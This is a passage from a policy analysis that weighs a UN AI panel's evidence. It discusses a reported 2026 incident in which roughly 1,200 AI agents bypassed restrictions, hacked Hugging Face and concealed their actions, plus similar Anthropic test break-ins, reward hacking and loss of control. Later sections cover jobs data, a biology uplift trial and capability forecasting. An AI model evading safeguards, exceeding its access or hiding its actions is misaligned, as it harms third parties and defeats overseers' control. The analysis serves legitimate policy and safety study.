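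Some news coverage was also imprecise about the dates. A UN News story, republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), placed the hack of Hugging Face "between May and July". The attack lasted three days, though the agents' misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests went back to May.

### What the panel took from others and what it added

The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Its statements fall into several kinds, which a government should not treat as equally certain:

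| Statement | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Agents bypassed restrictions and compromised parts of both companies' systems | Company disclosures and METR's investigation |
| Around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | METR's investigation |
| Network isolation, handling of credentials, monitoring and response all failed | The panel's reading of those reports |
| Greater capability can help misaligned agents find loopholes and hide what they do | Inference from the incident and wider research |
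| Halting this incident does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents | Inference |
| Aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity have safety practices that governments could adapt | Options, with no recommendation |

The inferences start from the brief's distinction between two kinds of failure, as quoted by Common Dreams. In the first, an AI system gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and making it more competent often helps. In the second, misalignment, a capable system's actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, and more competence can make this worse. For example, an agent that books the wrong train because it misread the timetable will do so less often as models improve, while one that has learned to raise its test score by interfering with the scoring will get better at interfering.

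The panel also explains how training can produce such goals. Developers reward a model for scoring well, and the model may learn ways of scoring well that they never intended (reward hacking) or learn to alter the scoring itself (reward tampering).

The panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's narrower definition also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. This incident was not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, because people did stop the agents, but the panel's definition could cover it, because for several days nobody was reliably constraining them. The panel avoided classifying the incident by writing that the *risk factors* for loss of control had come together. Bengio leads both reviews, and they should use the same definition before governments start using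 the term in negotiations.

### Whether one incident can support a claim about training

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes its broadest claim in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It says that current training methods can give AI agents goals of their own and lead them to knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. The word "can" makes this claim easier to defend, since one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen.

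However, the evidence in this case is stronger on what the agents did than on why they did it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame the way OpenAI set up the agents' task. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces the rules. To find out whether the training or the setup mattered more, researchers would have to run the same models in a better-designed test and differently trained models in this one, and the panel cannot do either.

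The two explanations conflict less than the critics suggest. An agent that takes a harmful shortcut against its developers' wishes is misaligned by the panel's definition, even if the developers carelessly left the shortcut open. The panel also wrote that such behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". So Tucker and colleagues go too far when they write that this is not a case of misalignment. Their point about emphasis is stronger, because a government that treats the incident mainly as a technical puzzle may forget to ask what the company should have done.

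The 1,200 agents were not independent, so statistically they are closer to one observation than to 1,200. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that they ran on models from one company, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. They could also read one another's messages, so one agent's bad idea could spread to the rest.

Bengio argues for a wider claim by saying that this was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals". Laboratory studies had found similar behaviour before, and 80,000 Hours reports that two other AI labs made disclosures after OpenAI's. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The Anthropic incidents make it less likely that the cause was specific to OpenAI. But Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so these incidents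 too leave it unclear whether the cause was the models' training or the test setup.

Most of what outsiders know about events inside OpenAI comes from the company or from reviewers it admitted. There is independent evidence of the break-in, because Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it five days before OpenAI confirmed its part. But OpenAI holds the records of the agents' messages and written reasoning, and the panel relied on what others had published from them.

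Together, these findings are decent evidence that current training methods can produce agents that behave this way. They don't show how often they do, or whether all the main developers' methods have the same fault.

The panel's more dramatic statement, that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", has weaker support. In the same paragraph of the press release, the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. An incident in which a company neglected basic precautions can't show that those precautions no longer work. Saxe, an outside expert whom Scientific American interviewed, thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he didn't know the details of OpenAI's setup. The panel's worry about future agents that understand their safeguards and plan around them is reasonable, but this incident is only indirect evidence for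 it.

### Describing what the agents wanted

The panel's wording makes its inferences harder to judge. It says that words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind. Elsewhere, as Tucker and colleagues point out, it writes that some agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, quotes the panel in Spanish as calling the agents' conduct malicious because the agents had identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, then carried them out and tried to hide them.

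Tucker and colleagues object that such reasoning is only plausible text that the model generates from its training data and the input, and that nobody should attribute intentions to an agent based on it. This is a good reason to distrust the word "willingly", which depends on reading the text as a sincere account of a motive. It is a weaker objection to the rest, because the records also show what the agents did, and a security team has to deal with an agent that conceals its actions whether or not it has intentions. The panel could have left out the language of willingness and malice without losing anything.

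### Whether the brief tells governments what to do

The panel says on its website that it reviewed approaches from other fields as possible options "rather than issuing recommendations". The approaches include incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. The panel also discusses civil liability, which would make companies pay for harm they cause, and how insurers could encourage them to prevent it. It notes that courts would struggle to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and that some losses could be too large for one firm to cover.

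Tucker and colleagues think the panel treats liability as secondary to technical fixes, and that companies' misconduct is already enough reason to act. Their complaint about balance is legitimate, but the panel's mandate barred it from endorsing their preferred remedy. A list of options is never quite neutral, because its writers choose which to include and how much space to give each. The best a non-prescriptive panel can do is scrutinise them all equally. To its credit, the panel was also sceptical about the technical options, and warned that practices from other industries may not be enough for more capable agents.

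The panel's use of precautionary reasoning is a harder case. Under the usual form of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures when harm could be serious or irreversible. The panel writes that there is no reliable estimate of how likely outcomes such as human extinction are, and that experts disagree about whether they are even plausible. It adds that this uncertainty isn't evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

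That addition is a correct point about evidence, because if nobody knows the probability, nobody knows that it is low. It would become a policy recommendation only if the panel went on to say that governments should therefore act now, since that depends on how much they are prepared to give up to avoid a danger of unknown size. The panel does not say this in its press release, but it comes close when it suggests that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security". At the UN, collective security is the Security Council's responsibility, so the phrase hints at who should deal with the problem.

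Few readers noticed the brief's restraint. The UN's own news service wrote that the panel "called" for safeguards to be adapted. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* turned "may be becoming" into a statement that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". The panel is partly responsible. The brief makes no recommendations, but the panel included one in the press release by quoting one of its members, Qinghua Lu: "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

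### What the members said on the day

At an event in New York on 21 September, panel members sounded calmer than their press release. A reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Joëlle Barral, the panel member from Google DeepMind, replied that scientists should work out what they know and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral's employer would benefit from a less alarmed public, but Ressa, who has no such interest, also criticised a debate in which AI is either about to kill everyone or unimportant.

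Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about the risks and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate" from that knowledge, which experts still disagree about. He added that the trouble with shouting very loudly is that someone else can do the same.

In the brief, the panel similarly separated what the incident shows from where the technology might lead. This partly makes up for the lack of calibrated language in its first report, because a minister can see which statements concern events that have happened. But the claim about training fits neither category, since it goes beyond the record of the incident without being a forecast. A confidence label such as IPBES's "established but incomplete" would have been useful there.

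### A lighter review than the yearly report

The panel does not appear to have published a review standard for either its briefs or its yearly reports. The main difference between the two is how much the panel had time to do. It worked on its first yearly report for 120 days, while the brief came out 26 days after its main sources, as an "advance unedited version".

The label is accurate. The panel promised to post updated versions on the same web page and keep the earlier ones available, an approach similar to the numbered versions of the World Health Organization's COVID-19 guideline. This suits a subject where new facts are likely to emerge, provided the panel explains what it has changed. Otherwise an official who relied on the September text would have to compare two documents line by line to see whether a finding still holds.

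Posting corrections later doesn't replace checking beforehand, particularly when the panel releases a brief just as world leaders are gathering, because most of them will only hear about the first version. The errors in the panel's first report show what can happen without outside reviewers. Even a week would have been enough for METR and the two companies to check the facts and for a few independent specialists to check the inferences. The panel could then have published their comments so that readers could see whether OpenAI had tried to soften anything.

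The Secretary-General did invite outside experts to respond after publication. He encouraged those from leading AI labs and AI safety institutes "to engage" further, according to dpa-AFX. Their comments could improve a second version, but the labs have an interest in its conclusions, which is another reason to publish the exchange.

At the end of September, the panel's website listed only this brief, still in its first version. The co-chairs had briefed the General Assembly in June, a few weeks before the break-in. According to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*, the findings are expected to feed into the Global Dialogue in May 2027. By then the brief will be eight months old, and OpenAI and its competitors will probably have released several more models.

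## What a review of existing research can and cannot establish

How much a synthesis-only panel can establish depends on the kind of claim it has to check. Claims like these often stand side by side in reports on AI, although the evidence for them differs greatly:

| Claim | AI example | What a review can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something has happened | Automated phone calls used a cloned voice to discourage voting | Usually settle it |
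| A public measure is rising | AI agents score higher on a cybersecurity test | Confirm the rise, but not what it means outside the test |
| AI causes an effect | AI reduces the hiring of young workers | Judge the comparisons that other people have made |
| No reliable safeguard exists | Nobody can reliably keep control of highly autonomous agents | Report what it looked for and failed to find |
| An unprecedented disaster has a given probability | AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction | Report experts' estimates and examine their reasons |

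Phone calls imitating President Biden went out before a 2024 primary election in New Hampshire. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a $6 million fine from the US communications regulator and a news report that a jury acquitted the consultant behind the calls. These are separate records of the same event, so a reviewer can be confident that it happened. Neither shows whether the calls caused anyone to stay at home instead of voting, which would take different evidence to establish.

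CyberGym is a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known flaws in real software. The UN panel reports that the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. A reviewer can check the scores, the dates and whether the test stayed the same. But reproducing a known flaw is easier than breaking into a company that is defending itself, so a government can't work out from the score how much more damage attackers will do.

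It is harder to show that no working safeguard exists than to show that a particular one fails. One successful attack is enough to show a failure, but a company may have a working safeguard that it hasn't published. A careful panel would define "reliable", list the methods it examined and give the date of its last search. It could then write that it had found no method that had passed an independent test against an agent trying to evade control. The UN panel wrote only that such methods "are lacking", and its one reference for this dates from 2015.

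Past experience provides almost no evidence about the probability of an unprecedented disaster. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is $p$ in any year, the probability of getting through $n$ years without one is $(1-p)^n$. About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, and $(1-p)^4$ drops to 5% only when $p$ reaches 53%. So by the usual statistical standard, four years without a catastrophe can't rule out a yearly chance of one in two. Almost everyone thinks the chance is lower, based on arguments about how a catastrophe might happen. A panel can check each step of those arguments and report how far experts' estimates differ, but it can't turn them into a measured probability.

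Claims about causes fall between these extremes, and they are the ones where a good reviewer can make the most difference.

### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The UN panel contrasted a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of young Americans in AI-exposed jobs with near-zero effects in Denmark, and took the difference as evidence that institutions matter. A month later, the American researchers revised their study. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP for firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million employees. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10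 ≈ 0.81).

The gap has grown, but by less than the headline figures of 13% and 19% suggest. The first version of the study reported 13%, using a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The gap was already 15% in July 2025 by the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, so part of the apparent increase comes from the change in method.

The researchers call their results descriptive, not causal, so the results do not establish whether AI caused the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. That explanation has weakened because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The declines are also concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to automate tasks.

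Other objections are harder to answer. Occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms. It also shrinks after controlling for education. Demand for graduates might have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be replacing the knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

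The Danish evidence comes from Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large language models, small labor market effects* (2025). They surveyed workers in 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024 about their chatbot use, linked the answers to official records, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not. This measures AI's effects more directly, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that firms that adopt AI already differ from other firms, and that AI can affect firms that don't adopt it, for example through competition.

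The two studies therefore differ in age group, period and method as well as country. They also agree more than the UN panel's summary suggests. In the American data, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by about 6% overall. An American study that reported only averages would have found a small effect too. For example, if young workers make up a tenth of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them reduces its total employment by only about 2%.

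A reviewer who had read both studies might write:

| Finding | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| There is no sign of widespread job losses from AI in the United States (to June 2026) or Denmark (to 2024) | High |
| Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations have lost ground to others of their age | High for the firms in the payroll data, medium for the country |
| AI is one cause of this | Low |
| Different institutions explain the difference between the two countries | Very low |

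Another reviewer could defend "medium" for AI as a cause. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. But it dates those effects from 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until late November that year, so something else may have started the decline. Brookings, an American think tank, describes research on AI and jobs as still in its "first inning", which is another reason for caution.

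The UN panel may be right about institutions. To find out, someone would have to calculate the American measure for Danes aged 22 to 25 up to the same month. Denmark has the records to do this. A synthesis-only panel could point out that the calculation is missing but couldn't do it itself.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

On biological weapons, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that "studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and using engineered agents. It adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. The passage cites no sources, not even the largest public experiment on the question, which had come out more than four months earlier.

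That experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), involved 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Participants in both groups spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and had to work out the methods themselves.

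Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the counts equal. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' chances by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling them.

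So few people succeeded that the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that AI made no difference.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI gave some help. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of those without it, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one model. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

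In the IPCC's calibrated language, 85.5% would count as "likely". A reviewer should hesitate to use the word, because the number comes from one site and an analysis that nobody had planned in advance. A level of confidence would be more suitable. A finding for governments might read:

*AI models available in mid-2025 matched or outperformed experts on many written tests of laboratory knowledge (high confidence). Access to them helped novices to get further with some laboratory tasks (medium confidence). There is limited evidence on whether it helped them to complete a whole sequence of tasks, because the only large trial could not exclude either a doubling or a reduction in success (low confidence in any estimate). No published trial has measured the effect of models released in 2026.*

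This wording is longer than the UN panel's sentence, but it separates knowing how to do something from being able to do it. The panel's "expertise threshold" could mean either. "Progressively" also implies a trend, and showing one would require at least two comparable measurements at different times. The panel's sentence may well be true of written knowledge, and the trial doesn't refute it. But a minister would probably read it as a statement about what an untrained person can do in a laboratory, for which there is much less evidence.

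The trial also can't show how many people could build a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks, some of them simplified. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models and specialised tools may give more help. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

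### Evidence that reviewers cannot see

Hong and colleagues registered their trial before it began. Registration is common in medicine, and it lets a reviewer look for trials that started but never reported a result. AI companies have no comparable public register for tests of their own models. If a company ran ten tests and published only the three most flattering, a reviewer would have no way to know about the other seven.

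Some evidence is kept secret for good reason. In the 2025 Safety Report, Bengio wrote that information on malicious actors, the technical obstacles they face and some AI safety assessments stays confidential to prevent misuse. He added that the law often prohibits testing. More openness would not solve this, since publishing a detailed test of biological capabilities could help an attacker. A panel can only say that the evidence exists and that its members have not seen it.

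Industry is also involved in much of the public evidence. The laboratory trial's advisory board included representatives of two funders, one of which was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The board advised on the design and authorised publication. A finding that chatbots gave novices little help is convenient for the companies that make chatbots. However, the funders had no authority over the design, an independent statistician assigned people to the groups, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know who had used AI. The study seems trustworthy, and a panel that excluded all industry-funded research would have lost the best evidence on the question. The panel should mention the funding next to the finding.

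Research can depend on AI companies in ways that are less obvious than funding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into those where AI replaces tasks and those where it assists workers, using Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude models. This classification is probably the best available, but it is based on one company's customers, and only Anthropic can see the original conversations.

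Both worked examples also come from rich countries. The UN panel warns that economic studies of AI focus on advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live. In Latin America, exposure to generative AI is concentrated among educated urban workers in formal jobs, so a finding about American graduates is weak evidence about a street trader in Lima.

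Reviewers can sometimes say which way missing evidence would shift a finding. For example, models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little online text than in English, so a panel that reviewed only English safeguard tests would make the safeguards look stronger than they are for many users. The panel could write that the published failure rates are probably too low for those languages, even without a figure for each one.

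### Two reviews with the same chair

Besides Bengio, three members of the UN panel (Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) are in the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, is also on the list.

Statisticians have a formula for how much correlated estimates are worth. If $n$ equally good estimates have errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging them is as useful as averaging

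$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With two reviews and a correlation of 0.8, the result is 2/1.8, or about 1.1. Nobody has measured the correlation between these two reviews, so 0.8 is only an illustration. But if they share people and sources, the second report may add little to the first.

The UN panel also cites the Safety Report, using both the 2026 edition and the October 2025 update. It cites the update when it warns that AI could help private actors with biological threats. That update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describes the evidence as "limited and contested" and notes that many studies lack peer review or independent replication. It cites two sources, both marked as coming from industry, for the claim that AI's usefulness varies between the stages of making a weapon. A minister who follows the UN panel's reference will therefore find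 another review, which in turn cites company documents.

Some overlap is unavoidable, since any two good reviews of a small field will use many of the same studies and experts. Citing the Safety Report also saved time for a panel on a tight deadline. But a mistake can pass from one report to the other and then look as if two bodies had confirmed it. Relying on an older review also makes it easier to miss newer work. Hong and colleagues published their trial four months after the October update, so the update could not have included it.

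The UN panel could reduce the problem without giving up Bengio's expertise. It could cite the original studies and have members who did not work on the Safety Report check any subject that the report also covers. If both teams published searchable lists of their sources, anyone could see how many studies they share. When the panel has to judge a finding of the Safety Report, Bengio could leave the final decision to his co-chair, Maria Ressa.

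### Filling gaps without doing new research

Where studies are missing, a panel can ask experts what they think. In structured expert judgement, organisers ask each expert the same precise question, collect the answers separately and combine them by a rule fixed in advance. Some methods first test the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. A panel that organises such an exercise is collecting new data, but it can cite one that someone else has run and still be doing synthesis.

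On productivity, the UN panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters. The economists' median estimate was that AI would add about 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advanced rapidly. Most of the disagreement among the experts surveyed was about how the economy would respond to a given rate of AI progress, and little was about how fast AI would progress. A funder who wanted to narrow the range of estimates would therefore do better to fund studies of workplaces than another test of AI models.

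Experts can also be badly wrong. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. That would have been about 21 people in the AI group, but only four succeeded. The trial's interval is wide enough that AI could still have roughly doubled the success rate, as they predicted, but they greatly underestimated how hard the work was for both groups. A panel that relied on their judgement in early 2025 would have been too alarmed about what novices could do.

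Requesting data stays more clearly within the limits of synthesis. The UN panel already writes that national statistical offices need more access to developers' data to measure AI's effects on jobs and wages. Each year, it could send companies a few written questions, such as how many tests of biological capabilities they had run and how many they had published. Companies could refuse to answer, but the panel could publish its questions and their replies, including refusals. It should use only answers it can publish, so that others can check its findings.

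National AI institutes could supply tests that companies don't. A panel could usefully request, for example, a larger repeat of the laboratory trial. The repeat would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as the original, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% with the usual two-sided test. The panel could publish that calculation and let the institutes decide whether to run the trial. If it commissioned the trial, chose the tasks and later judged the result, it would be doing research itself. Keeping these roles apart worked in the CFC-11 case, where a separate monitoring network made the measurements that the ozone panels assessed.

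A drawback of relying on national institutes is that few countries have one that can test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute already houses most of the Safety Report's secretariat, so using its tests as well would give the UK government even more influence over what the reviews contain. Asking institutes in two or three countries to run the same test would take longer but give more convincing results.

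Under the EU's AI Act, the EU's scientific panel can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. No UN body has this power. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons. The Commission can then demand information from the company or have the model evaluated. The panel doesn't have to do its own research to issue an alert, so it could rely on published studies alone.

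However, an alert makes a panel part of law enforcement. Alerts work in the EU because the Commission has legal powers over companies that sell there. The UN has no regulator to receive an alert, and a panel that named a model as dangerous would find it hard to remain non-prescriptive. The UN panel's closest equivalent is a thematic brief, which any government with its own regulator can act on. Of the other remedies, only commissioned tests need new powers, and requests for data would probably achieve the most for the least money.

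### Whether demanding evidence delays action

Some researchers worry that this care over evidence will help opponents of regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that a very high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay action. They also cite an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in where governments set the standard of proof.

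Casper and colleagues want the first AI rules to produce evidence, for example by making companies document and disclose more about their systems. This avoids part of the evidence dilemma, because a government needs much less proof to require a report than to ban a product.

On the other side of the debate, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue in the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy should be based on evidence and should also speed up its production. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a broad view of evidence, which includes simulations and the history of other industries as well as harms that have already occurred. On this view, governments can base policy on evidence without waiting for a disaster.

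The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, and Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani are both credited as authors on the 2026 Safety Report. People still disagree about what to do while the evidence remains thin. Whether it is reasonable to wait for more depends on the kind of claim. It is reasonable to ask for better data before passing a law to protect young workers' jobs, because the data will arrive within a year or two. But only the disaster itself would provide direct proof of a disaster without precedent, so someone who insists on that proof has in effect decided against acting.

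Casper and colleagues' worry also applies to how a panel reports its findings. A lobbyist could accurately quote the laboratory trial as showing that AI gives novices no significant help, even though the trial would have missed a tripling of the odds of success about a quarter of the time. A panel can make this kind of misuse harder by stating, in the same sentence as the result, how large an effect the study could have missed.

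## How a yearly review can keep up with AI

A carefully worded finding can still be out of date by the time a minister reads it. The delay has three parts. Researchers take $L$ months to get from a test to a published study, and the panel takes another $P$ months to get from its literature cut-off to publication. The report then ages until the next one replaces it. If a new report comes out every $I$ months, someone who opens the current one on a random day will be reading it $I/2$ months after publication, on average. The average age of the newest evidence in it is therefore

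$$T = L + P + \frac{I}{2}$$

If a measure doubles every $D$ months and the report gives only the last measured value, that value is too low by a factor of $2^{T/D}$ $T$ months after the measurement.

Suppose studies take six months to appear, the panel's own work takes two, and reports are yearly. The evidence in the latest report is then eight months old at publication and 20 months old just before the next report, or 14 months old on average. After 14 months, a measure that doubles every seven months will have grown to four times the reported figure, and one that doubles every four months to about 11 times. With four-month doubling, the current value is four times the reported figure on the day of publication and 32 times just before the next report.

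These are the effects of changing one or two of the illustrative inputs:

| Schedule | Average age of evidence | Factor if $D$ = 4 | Factor if $D$ = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly report, studies six months old | 14 months | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| The same, but the panel needs one month instead of two | 13 months | 9.5 | 3.6 |
| Quarterly reports, studies six months old | 9.5 months | 5.2 | 2.6 |
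| Yearly report, studies one month old | 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Quarterly reports, studies one month old | 4.5 months | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Accepting newer studies helps the review keep up with AI slightly more than publishing four times as often, and it requires far less writing from the panel. But the panel then has to use studies that hardly anyone else has checked.

Real delays depend on the subject. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluating a model takes one to two weeks or more, so a test score can be less than a month old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their payroll figures about two months after the period they cover. The laboratory trial with novices used models from mid-2025 and came out in early 2026. The UN panel is a little faster than the illustration, because its newest dated source was a month old and its next report is due ten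 months after the first. If it used six-month-old studies, its evidence would be 12 months old on average, and a measure that doubles every four months would grow eightfold in that time.

The formula also leaves out the time before outsiders can test a model. In November 2026 METR published a study of AI development inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the study covered three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October.

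METR worked on that study from 12 August to 29 October and published it a week later, which is about as fast as research can be done. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to censor the study and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. A panel that cites the study is passing on METR's judgement, since nobody else can check the data. Some of the evidence came from informal polls, which were even faster to collect. Employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered their answers very weak evidence.

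### Where the doubling times come from

To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its test results. In its simplest form, the chance that the model completes a task that takes a skilled person a time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t = h$.

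The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The four-month case is based on the 131-day figure, which is 4.3 months. At the 89-day rate, evidence 14 months old would understate the horizon by a factor of about 28.

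Part of the apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. When METR changed the tasks, its estimated horizon for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A panel that compared an old-set figure with a new-set figure would therefore get the growth rate wrong.

Measured growth in the time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's values for two Anthropic models released about three months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes. The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 40%, though the margins of error are wide for both.

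### Why the factor does not apply to risk

A model's danger does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can handle. Suppose a cyberattack takes an expert 40 hours. Raising the time horizon from one hour to 11 would make little difference to that attack, but raising it further to 120 hours might let someone with no training carry it out. The danger also depends on who can use the model and how good the defences are, and neither has a known doubling time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is.

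Even for capabilities, the factor applies only to certain kinds of task. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR (2026) reports similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It estimates that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

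Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

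The sharpest criticism comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could handle there with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. The data cover only four months at one company, and both measures can be right, because real work is messier than a test. But if the doubling time for real work is longer than seven months, a yearly report would understate the length of real tasks AI can handle by less than a factor of four. A panel should print both figures and say which kind of work each describes.

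### What had changed since the July report

Some figures in the first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI were already old when it came out. Its chart of time horizons had a scale labelled only up to four hours, but METR had posted a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on a public web page on 20 February, more than four months earlier. The panel's own process caused this delay, since the newer figure was already public.

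The report's test scores become outdated in a different way. At the pace the panel reported for Humanity's Last Exam, a 14-month-old score would be about 32 percentage points too low. But the formula doesn't apply to the best scores on FrontierMath and on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning where the best models reach about 95%, because those scores can't double. They will still be roughly correct in 2027.

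The panel's estimate of the pace of progress may also need revising. It reported that the best score on Epoch AI's combined index had risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The two figures are hard to compare because METR used Anthropic's version of the index, looked at one company and included unreleased models. According to Infobae, Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models. The panel's estimate could therefore still be right for publicly available models.

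On jobs, the delay did little harm. The panel's figure for young Americans in exposed occupations was roughly 15%. The revised figure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues published a month later was 19%, partly because they had changed their method. A minister who relied on the July report would have been right about the direction of the effect and roughly right about its size.

### When the test can no longer measure the best models

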